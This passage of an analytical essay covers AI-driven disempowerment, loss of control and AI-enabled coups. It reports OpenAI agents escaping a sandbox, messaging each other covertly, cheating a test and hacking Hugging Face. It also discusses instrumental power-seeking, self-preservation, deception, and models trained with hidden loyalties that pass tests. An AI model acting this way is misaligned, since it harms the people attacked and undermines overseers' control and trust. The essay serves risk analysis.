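Each of the three losses weakens people's defences against the next. For example, falling demand for workers reduces their political influence by making a general strike less effective. In the invented economy where capital grows a hundredfold and replaces workers fairly easily, a strike by everyone would cut output by 84 per cent at the start but only 24 per cent at the end. The later strikers would be better paid than their grandparents were, but the government could hold out until they gave up.

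People would still have their votes, but to use them well they would have to notice when an institution is failing them, work out who is responsible and tell a good remedy from a bad one. If they leave these judgements to AI, their resistance depends on what the AI tells them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in the most advanced AI. Resistance could weaken without anyone at these companies lying, if their assistants were slightly less thorough about the case for taxing AI companies.

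With less opposition, ministries and firms can delegate more decisions, which they then find harder to take back, as the wholesaler's directors did. A ministry whose AI system drafts its laws and advises on what they mean has little reason to keep lawyers who could do that work without it. Ministers still sign the laws, but human primacy in deciding has become a formality. If the ministry has asked its system to raise output, the system will often do this best by helping firms replace more workers, which reduces labour's share of income again and restarts the cycle.

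A remedy for one loss can make another worse. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it reduces the social imbalance, but people then depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes and so has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Similarly, a government that regulates chatbot output to protect people's judgement gains more power over the information its citizens receive.

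But a loop can reinforce itself without growing without limit. The arithmetic is the same as for whether Good's machines keep improving. Suppose that a loss anywhere in the loop causes a loss four-fifths as large at the next point. After three links, a first loss of 10 comes back as a further loss of about 5, then 2.6, and the total loss at the starting point levels off at about 20. If each loss instead caused one a tenth larger, every round would add more than the last. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that the links exist, but don't measure their strength. They suggest that researchers start by tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws.

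### States that don't need their citizens

The closest real-world parallel is the rentier state, whose government gets its revenue from oil or another resource instead of taxing its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues use it to show that governments become less responsive when they depend less on their citizens. People who pay no tax participate less in politics, and rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Writers who apply the comparison to AI speak of an "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", a common name for bad government and slow growth in many resource-rich countries.

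Qatar gives some idea of what relative disempowerment might be like. Its citizens are among the richest people in the world, but they can't vote the emir out of office. They make up only about a tenth of the population, and foreigners without political rights do most of the work. Norway, by contrast, already had a long-established parliament, independent courts and strong unions when it found oil in 1969, and it put its oil money into a public fund that elected politicians still control. If Norway is the better guide, the strength of a country's institutions before the AI income arrives matters most.

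However, both governments still need people to staff their hospitals, tax offices and armies. The comparison may understate the danger, because AI might be able to do these jobs and oil can't. It may also overstate the danger, because a profitable AI company, unlike an oil field, can leave the country. A government that lived on taxes from a few such companies would still have to keep them satisfied, though it wouldn't have to satisfy millions of taxpayers.

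### Collapse or drift

A year before Kulveit and colleagues' paper, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished AI catastrophes by how they come about in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Many AI systems contribute to the damage, which spreads within particular sectors before those sectors begin to weaken one another.

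In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments can't agree on a response because nobody trusts anyone, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

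Social imbalance and weakened judgement both help to cause Kasirzadeh's collapse, but it ends very differently from gradual disempowerment. In Kulveit and colleagues' version of disempowerment, the power stays on, crime falls and the economy grows while people have less and less say. A regulator watching for blackouts and market crashes would see nothing wrong. Kasirzadeh's collapse is also unlikely to end human primacy permanently, because it would take down the power stations and chip factories that AI needs. The survivors might well be the most capable agents on Earth again, though in dreadful circumstances.

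Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that people couldn't recover from one, since most economies grew again within a year or two.

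### Jedlička's objection

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences finds it implausible that society would slide towards disaster with little resistance, as it does in both accounts. He objects that the accounts contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to more losses and nothing counteracts them. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to accept the results. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

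People respond to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. If the public blames AI for a wave of lay-offs, it matters less politically whether AI caused them.

Beliefs can then turn into organised action. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or autonomy to AI.

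He also expects countries to diverge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and might absorb job losses better than the United States. China's Communist Party can control both how companies use AI and what people say about it. Early choices can last a long time, as with Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. Companies and governments are making similar choices about AI now, such as whether to let anyone download a model or keep it on the company's own servers.

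Jedlička's last omission is psychological. Some people will become attached to AI systems, and he cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. Others will feel that an assistant is running their lives and rebel against it. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. Attachment would probably speed up the erosion of judgement, while reactance would slow it.

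Jedlička is right that both accounts say little about conflict, but he exaggerates when he says they contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulative catastrophe zigzags to allow for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. So the disagreement is mostly about how strong the resistance would be, which could make a large difference. In the loop where every link makes the loss a tenth larger, if protest undid half of the damage in each round, the total loss would level off at about three times the first loss.

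Kulveit and colleagues reply, with good reason, that the loop gradually removes people's means of resistance. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed them to write scripts. Reactance only helps people who feel that they are losing something, and many of Claude's users approved of conversations that had misled them. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens gives up some growth, and the more it gives up, the more its companies gain by evading the rules. The countries whose people have the least say could end up with the strongest economies. This suggests that resistance works best early, while employers and governments still need people.

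### The social singularity

People who resist early have to act on what they expect AI to do. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a break in society that comes from expecting the technological Singularity, whether or not it ever arrives. People start to behave as if the Singularity were inevitable or already under way, and their response becomes powerful enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments regulate it. Ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't count as a social singularity.

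The prediction of a Singularity could therefore frighten people into preventing one. Jedlička doesn't claim this will happen. Governments might ignore the warnings, or crush a revolt and so strengthen the existing order for decades. He also allows that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before an uprising interrupted it.

Expectations can also strengthen the loop. If a student gives up translation because she expects machines to take over, one fewer person can check their work. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence first may hurry. The social singularity could slow AI down, speed it up or provoke a crackdown, so the concept is more useful for widening the range of futures people consider than for predicting any of them. Jedlička says much the same about his framework as a whole.

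### The AI workers' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies acted on this expectation by publishing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement containing Clark's warning about automated AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that automation, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324.

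A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

The letter supports Jedlička in one respect, because people inside the industry saw a danger and organised before any Singularity. But the signatories don't fit his forecast very well, since he expected AI companies' employees to be the loyalists. Most employees didn't sign, though. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces an estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per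 cent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

Governments also acted. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls had already forced the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and that US officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws in September called the recent behaviour of AI agents a warning shot.

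But good intentions may not be enough. The signatories write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Another letter from 2026 shows the same problem. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how nearly a thousand employees asked their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place.

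The race continued after July. As of 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had recently released new models. These releases don't contradict the letter, which asked only for the ability to slow down, so a fairer test is whether that ability now exists. By early December, according to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company and had proposed a way to measure the industry's progress, and Amodei had set out what he wanted from legislation. These are voluntary steps and proposals, and none would stop a company that wanted to go faster.

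The letter shows that people notice danger and organise against it, but they have not yet changed the incentives. It falls short of a social singularity because it hasn't redirected the industry. The suspended models are better evidence that societies can correct course, since the government made a company act against its commercial interests. But the government stopped only particular products, and only for a few weeks, and the companies went on building better ones.

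The signatories also had leverage because their employers needed them, and a company that ignores its best researchers risks losing them to a rival. Most people may lose this leverage, and the signatories could lose it too if they fail, since the letter is about automating their work. They were responding to a break-in, which anyone could recognise as a failure. The three losses may never cause such alarm, because nobody has to explain to the press why a student didn't learn to frame her own questions or why labour's share of income fell by another percentage point.

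In late November, commentators began to argue about whether humanity would end up handing power to AI. Zvi, in *AI #196*, writes that if people can't avoid a handover without doing something even worse, perhaps they shouldn't build such powerful systems. He adds a week later that opposing a handover isn't a plan for preventing one. Kulveit and colleagues had similarly admitted in 2025 that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

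### Do the losses need a sudden Singularity?

Each of the three losses can happen gradually, so neither they nor the loop connecting them requires a sudden Singularity. But the loop does require AI to replace people in nearly every role that gives them leverage. If progress stopped once machines could do all office work, societies would still depend on human nurses, builders and soldiers. Accountants would lose much of their bargaining power, but a government that had to recruit its army from their families would still have to take some notice of them. Slow progress that eventually covered all work would therefore threaten human influence more than a sudden advance limited to mathematics.

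Speed matters more for whether people could reverse the losses. A slow change gives them more elections to respond, but also time to get used to each step, and the workers' letter came after a shock. A fast change is easier to notice but leaves less time to act. Some forecasters now expect a fast change. Zvi reports in *AI #194* that a study of how quickly AI research is accelerating led many people to shorten their forecasts, and that forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's main scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027. Zvi thinks people have revised their forecasts too much.

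If Kokotajlo is right, machines could make human workers, advisers and soldiers unnecessary almost at once, leaving the three losses little time to reinforce one another. Otherwise, the losses could still happen, but it would be harder to show that they were permanent. For them to be permanent, people would have to lose their economic leverage, their judgement and their influence over the police and army before they used any of these to recover the others.

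## How the three arguments differ from loss of control

If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, many people will worry more about whether anyone can still switch AI systems off than about wages or students' essays. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, so this is about as close to a standard definition as the field has.

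An event counts as loss of control only if it meets both parts of the definition. A warehouse robot that doesn't respond to its operator has malfunctioned, but this isn't loss of control if someone can easily stop it by cutting the power. Some experts think loss of control could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would detect the problem in time to stop it.

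### Wrong goals and the pursuit of power

The standard argument for expecting loss of control runs:

1. Companies will build AI systems that can carry out long plans in pursuit of a goal.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that nobody intended.
3. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it with more resources, and if nobody switches the system off or changes the goal.
4. So a capable system with the wrong goal has reason to acquire power and resist correction.
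5. If it is capable enough, it will succeed, and people won't be able to regain control.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the second premise with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learnt to go to that spot, which looked exactly like learning to collect the coin as long as the coin stayed there.

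The third premise is called instrumental convergence. An agent that runs a shop can keep the shelves full more reliably if it has more money, more lorries and no manager who might shut it down. The same would be true if its goal were to keep the shelves empty. The argument therefore doesn't require malice or consciousness, but it does require a system that pursues its goal persistently, because one that gave up easily would have little use for power.

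A system also needs an opportunity to do harm. A misaligned system can do little harm if it only answers questions about train tickets, but it could do a great deal if it manages a power grid. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the setting in which people deploy a system as a separate condition, alongside its abilities and its tendency to use them against human wishes.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that the loss-of-control argument relies on, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It concludes that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of its likelihood. Deception has the broadest support, while the two studies of whether AI can copy itself and survive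 independently have conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to the real world. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous abilities could, because a realistic test might mean letting a system try to escape. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

### Five points of comparison

The three losses differ from loss of control in ways that matter to anyone trying to prevent them:

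| | Loss of control | Machines directing humans | Erosion of subjectivity | Social imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Systems with goals nobody intended | Seizure, or competition that rewards delegation | AI that removes the need to judge | Machines that replace labour and have few owners |
| Speed | Possibly days | Years, if by delegation | Decades, as new generations grow up | Years to decades |
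| Visibility | Hidden at first, then perhaps obvious | Low, since people keep their titles | Low, since results may improve | High, since it appears in statistics |
| Reversibility | Extremely costly or impossible | Possible while people can manage without the machines | Possible while somebody can still teach | Possible while the losers have votes or leverage |
| Success | People can correct or stop any system | People can overrule machines at a bearable cost | People can judge a new problem unaided and answer for it | People who own little can still change the rules |

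Loss of control is irreversible, or nearly so, by definition. For the other three, permanence is a further claim that somebody has to prove.

Loss of control and the losses described in the three arguments are also hard to see for different reasons. A misaligned system has a reason to hide what it is doing. A student who hands in an AI's essay knows she didn't write it, and her teacher may know too, but neither has any reason to count her case alongside the many others like it.

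A country could prevent loss of control completely and still suffer the other three harms. Every AI system there might stop the moment its owner tells it to, while five families own nearly all of the systems, ministers sign laws they couldn't have drafted, and hardly anyone under forty can work out which of two witnesses is lying.

### If alignment were solved

If engineers solve alignment, so that every AI system reliably pursues the goals its designers or users intend, the standard argument for loss of control fails at its second premise. A system might still gather money or computing power, but only because someone wanted it to, and it would hand them back on request. Uuk and colleagues point out that alignment with the developer's objectives is sufficient for control but not necessary, since good enough safeguards might contain even a misaligned system.

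Solving alignment would defeat the standard argument for loss of control, but loss of control would still be possible. Bengio and colleagues mention people who might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe that humans should have less control over AI. A system that escaped on such instructions and then obeyed nobody would be doing what its user intended.

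For the same reason, the argument that machines will come to direct humans can no longer rely on machines seizing control, but it can still rely on humans delegating decisions to them. The wholesaler's pricing system never acted against instructions, and the managers would have stopped reviewing its quotes sooner if they had known that it would always pursue their goals.

Aligning a firm's system with its directors doesn't remove the pressure to delegate, which comes from other firms. A defender of alignment can reply that the directors also want to stay in charge, so an aligned system would warn them that nobody in the firm could price a part any more, and might offer to train some recruits. This would help a firm without rivals. But the directors want to stay in business too, and if a rival's equally loyal system is cutting costs, theirs may honestly advise them that they can't afford the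 training.

"Alignment" can mean something more ambitious. Bengio and colleagues say a system may be misaligned with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system aligned with society might refuse to help a firm get rid of its last competent managers. But society would first have to decide how much human control it wanted. People disagree about that, and leaving the decision to machines would be another form of delegation.

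Subjectivity remains at risk even when AI systems are aligned, because the perfect adviser is already aligned and a student who asks an aligned assistant for an essay will get one. Alignment would still remove some of the harm. Today's systems often tell people what they want to hear instead of what is true, which most users don't want on reflection. If alignment corrected this, fewer people would come away from a conversation with Claude believing that their neighbours were spying on them.

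The perfect adviser would sometimes tell the student to write the essay herself, but after thinking it over, she may still insist that the assistant write it. If it obeys, she loses the practice, but if it overrules her for her own good, it takes a decision about her education away from her. Helpful suggestions can also influence people, as in a study cited by Bengio and colleagues in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted the opinions in their texts, and then their own opinions, towards the ones it suggested.

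The argument about social imbalance is almost unaffected, because it never assumed that the machines had the wrong goals. Solving alignment would probably make workers easier to replace. Much of the work of controlling AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to grow, would disappear if AI no longer needed watching. The profits would go to the machines' owners, exactly as the owners intended. (Obedient machines could also help a few people to rule everyone else, which is a separate danger.)

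The *International AI Safety Report* similarly lists loss of control under "malfunctions", and effects on jobs and human autonomy under "systemic risks". Engineers may be able to repair a malfunction, but a machine that puts a translator out of work by translating well has no fault to repair.

### The Hugging Face incident

The reverse test is whether the three losses follow when control fails. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to work separately in isolated environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the agents' hacking abilities under reduced safeguards. The agents found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages, and they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network. About 1,200 agents exchanged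 more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the cheated results accepted. Their efforts were pointless, because OpenAI's scoring didn't work the way they believed.

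This is good evidence for the second premise of the standard argument, since OpenAI wanted to measure skill and the agents pursued a pass mark. It also gives the third premise some support, since some agents set aside their own tasks and began to collect access and information that might be useful to the group. Others noted in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and at least one paused until another told it to go ahead. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that models showing such behaviour in laboratories typically failed in basic ways or got caught, but these agents kept up their attack on a real company for days.

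The incident is much weaker evidence for the final step, that people won't be able to regain control. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company began stopping the test runs that day. It later quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed other training. The agents were outside anyone's control for a time, but regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly, so the incident doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition. It does meet Uuk and colleagues' broader definition, under which developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

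OpenAI could act only once it knew what was happening. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was. More careful agents might have gone unnoticed for longer. The outside evidence is also limited, because OpenAI asked the two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

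Humans kept their authority. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee a review. Unauthorised access gave no agent the right to decide anything at either company, and nobody's work or vote counted for less afterwards.

OpenAI's response may do more to change who makes decisions. The company says its safeguards will have to work as fast as the agents, and it is using much more computing power to automatically monitor what models write as they reason. This is sensible, because nobody could read 70,000 messages as they arrived. But it means people will rely on machines' reports about other machines, so a remedy for loss of control can lead to more delegation.

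OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it might be the last one we get.

### The same loss under another name?

Loss of primacy overlaps with loss of control, but either can happen without the other. The benevolent guardian is a case of both. It works exactly as its makers intended, yet it fits Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control because it is outside anyone's control and nobody can regain it. But humans can lose first place in ability while keeping control, as Turing saw. The Hugging Face incident shows that they can also lose control for a time while keeping first place.

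Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer the objector a much broader definition. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which a person can lose without any AI gaining it. It requires four things:

- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
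- helpers whose own goals fit the main goal well enough.

By this definition, all three losses are losses of control. KunYuan's student, who can't frame her own question, is losing the ability to set goals. The wholesaler's directors can want to serve remote customers, but their cycle of observing and deciding no longer works without the system. A worker whose labour nobody needs may lack the capacity to get what he wants. The standard argument is about helpers with the wrong goals, which is the only one of the four problems that alignment directly fixes.

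Chin and colleagues make a reasonable choice, since people care about controlling AI mainly because they care about what happens to their own lives. But they also warn that writers often confuse losing control of AI systems with losing the ability to influence the world. Using one name for both would add to the confusion. Much of the research on loss of control leaves out delegation. Bengio and colleagues' chapter covers only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and refers readers elsewhere for the "passive" kind, in which people come to rely on AI too much. Uuk and colleagues also exclude passive loss of control. A minister who heard that scientists were working on loss of control might wrongly assume that this included delegation.

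### Which danger is the distraction?

People who fear loss of control can make the opposite objection, that the three arguments distract from a more urgent danger. If a superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no students to teach and no wages to tax. Extinction could also happen suddenly and would leave no chance to recover, whereas a country that has taught one generation badly can try to teach the next one better.

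This is a good reason for anyone who could work on either problem to choose loss of control. An alignment researcher who switched to working on inheritance tax would waste a rare skill. But most tax economists and headteachers can't do alignment research, so their work on the other losses takes little away from alignment. Ministers' time is a more serious constraint, because a government may pass only one large AI law in a decade.

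The objection also assumes that the three losses can be dealt with later. One of the main reasons firms keep people in charge of AI systems is fear that the systems will do something nobody wanted. If engineers removed that fear, firms would probably delegate faster at once, and governments that had put off deciding which jobs and judgements to protect would have little time to decide.

Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources neither to dismiss loss of control nor to divert resources to it from risks with stronger evidence. They also warn against comparing the evidence too mechanically, because loss of control has a complicated chain of causes and may look less well supported than a simpler risk that is no more dangerous. The same is true of the claim that AI will erode judgement over generations, which nobody can test in under twenty years.

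Some critics think that loss of control is itself the distraction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI to find their unstated assumptions. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 items, and removed duplicates and papers that didn't focus on the subject. At least two of the three reviewers read each remaining paper. They asked how it defined AI, how it linked AI to existential risk, how it dealt with time and probability, and which material and social conditions it considered.

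Many of the papers present AI as a rival to humans and treat success at games and benchmarks as a sign of general ability. Many also bring in consciousness or sentience, often assuming without explanation that machines will acquire it. Calculated probabilities are very common, and Bareis and colleagues think they give speculation an air of precision. One paper, for example, suggests that one type of AI system could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, investment, ownership or politics on which AI depends. Thorstad, who discusses bottlenecks and physical limits, is one of the few exceptions.

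Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. The phrase, which they borrow, means problems that it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. They argue that public attention is limited, so attention to one imagined future takes it away from another or from present problems.

Much of this criticism is about how people have argued for the risk, and the standard argument can still hold. Consciousness isn't part of that argument, and the agents attacked Hugging Face though no one had settled whether they were conscious. The search was also done almost two years before the attack. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't include every publication or every view in the field. They also note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so their sample may leave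 out some of the best arguments on both sides.

Their point about missing social conditions is harder to answer, and the Hugging Face incident partly supports it. A company chose to run the test with reduced safeguards, and an early sighting didn't reach the people who needed to know. An account of only the agents' abilities and goals would leave out much of what went wrong.

The same criticism applies to some of the three arguments more than others. The social imbalance argument starts with who owns the machines, so it already includes much of what Bareis and colleagues find missing. The gorilla problem describes the kind of contest between humans and machines that they object to, and it is convincing only when it also includes firms, rivals and customers.

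## How the three arguments differ from concentration of power

If AI systems reliably obey their owners, it matters a great deal who the owners are. In the passage Joy reproduced, a tiny elite controls the large machines and no longer needs anybody else's labour, but the passage doesn't explain how the elite would gain that control or keep it. Later writers on concentration of power have tried to explain both.

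### How a few people could seize a country

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because the commandos they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers, police officers, clerks and technicians, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn others.

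Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection even in established democracies. They give three reasons:

- AI can replace the people whose cooperation a plotter needs. A general with enough autonomous drones doesn't have to persuade any pilots, and a president whose ministries run on AI doesn't have to worry about officials resigning.
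- Developers can make AI loyal to a few people. A head of state might openly demand systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company might do it secretly, by training models that pass every test but serve him when it matters. If those models helped to build later ones, they could pass the loyalty on, perhaps to robots that the army buys.
- A few people may have the best AI to themselves. With systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, they could gain power step by step until a coup was easy.

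The first reason is about the future, since no army can yet replace its soldiers with machines. The third is closer to present conditions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that AI companies often use models internally long before releasing them. A lead of a few months wouldn't be enough for a coup today, but it could be if AI research sped up so much that a few months brought years of progress.

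Secret loyalties are harder to assess, because nobody has found one in a deployed system, and a well-hidden one would leave little evidence. The Hugging Face incident suggests that a company could overlook one, since OpenAI's staff missed the significance of the early warning signs. The incident should also worry a coup plotter, because the agents did something their owner hadn't asked for. If he replaced his soldiers and officials with machines, he would lose the people who could help him if the machines stopped obeying, and his coup could end with AI in power.

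### Power and inequality

Social imbalance differs from concentration of power because it concerns how much people have, not whether anyone can stop those at the top. By most estimates, Sweden's wealth is among the most unequally divided in Europe, yet Swedish governments lose elections and leave office. Uruguay had long been one of the most equal countries in Latin America when its president and army closed parliament in June 1973, and civilian rule didn't return until 1985. A dictator with obedient machines could even pay everyone the same generous income, which would reduce income inequality but still leave people unable to vote him out.

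Inequality can nevertheless lead to a seizure of power, because AI would make it easier to turn money into force. A fortune of $500 billion could pay ten million people $50,000 each for a year's work, but nobody could recruit that many people for a plot without some of them exposing it. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, the fortune would buy the equivalent of 100 million workers for a year. If the AI systems were loyal to their owner, they would also keep the plot secret.

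Very rich people might also have more reason to seize power. If voters were about to halve the top tenth's share of income, some owners of capital might want to prevent the election. Trammell and Patel's tax on capital would reduce inequality if it worked, but the owners would learn of it during a long public debate, while they still had the means to resist.

Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, thinks a handful of very rich people are more likely to use AI to set up a global police state than AI agents are to turn on their creators. He warns that oligarchs commanding swarms of agents could become more powerful than most governments. He doesn't estimate how likely either outcome is, and agents have already attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. But he is right that a tax on extreme wealth can protect democracy as well as help the poor. It would do less to stop a president or a general,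 who can take power without owning the machines he commands.

### Whose primacy is worth protecting

Suppose a coup of this kind succeeds worldwide, and one man rules through machines that do whatever he tells them. Humans are no longer the most capable, but a human still makes the most important decisions, and the law, which he now writes, still entitles a human to make them. He has preserved human primacy in both decision-making and law, but about eight billion other people have no way to overrule or remove him.

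"Human primacy" can therefore mean either that one human comes first or that humans together do. Most of the objections to the benevolent guardian apply equally to the dictator. In Pettit's terms, even a kind dictator is a master. Kolodny's complaint about being set beneath another person is stronger in the dictator's case, since the guardian stands above all people equally. Loyalty to humanity doesn't support the dictator's rule either, just as a Basque's wish for Basques to run their own affairs isn't met if one Basque runs everything and nobody can vote against him.

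The human primacy worth protecting is the kind people share by each having some part in choosing, correcting and dismissing whoever governs. If one person ruled everyone, the other eight billion would seem to gain little from that ruler being human, though they might find him easier to understand and a few might know him. A government that gave one official unlimited emergency powers to keep AI under human control could therefore end the primacy that people share.

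The dictator might not keep his power for long, either. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that kings once owned everything and had absolute power, but ended up as figureheads. England's aristocrats had land and political connections, but most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution went to others. A ruler who gets all his information from machines, and accepts their plans because the plans work, could also become a figurehead.

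Kings had to bargain with parliaments and merchants for money, whereas obedient machines wouldn't demand anything in return for their help. A world dictator would also have no rival forcing him to delegate. He could still lose the habit of judging for himself, as could anyone with an adviser that is nearly always right. Then no human would really be in charge, though everyone would still be following one man's orders.

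### A human or a machine in charge

In the rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a person who takes over the world with an AI system that does. He begins with people and AI in general. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can watch them much more closely than a society can watch its members. He therefore expects AI to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

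But a person or AI system that seizes power probably has worse values than the average of its kind, which could reverse the comparison. Suppose we score the values of humans and AI systems. The average human scores 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The average AI system scores 1, but with a standard deviation of 3, because we know much less about what future systems will value. If only those who score below −1 seize power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8, so the AI systems that seize power are worse even though AI systems overall are better.

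Davidson offers a graph with the same message but doesn't think it is quite right. In his view, whether an AI system seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects the law and accepts correction, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. A takeover would show that the system's developers had failed to make it accept correction, but they could still have given it decent values. If seizing power were unrelated to values, the AI systems that did it would again average 1 and the humans 0.

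People willing to make themselves dictators are probably much more likely than most to be ruthless and self-obsessed, and some are sadistic or vengeful, traits Davidson thinks are less likely in AI. He also worries that a human ruler would make disastrous mistakes, though taking advice from AI could prevent many of them. However, a ruler who already has everything has less reason to mistreat people. Davidson leans towards thinking that rule by AI would be less bad than rule by a human.

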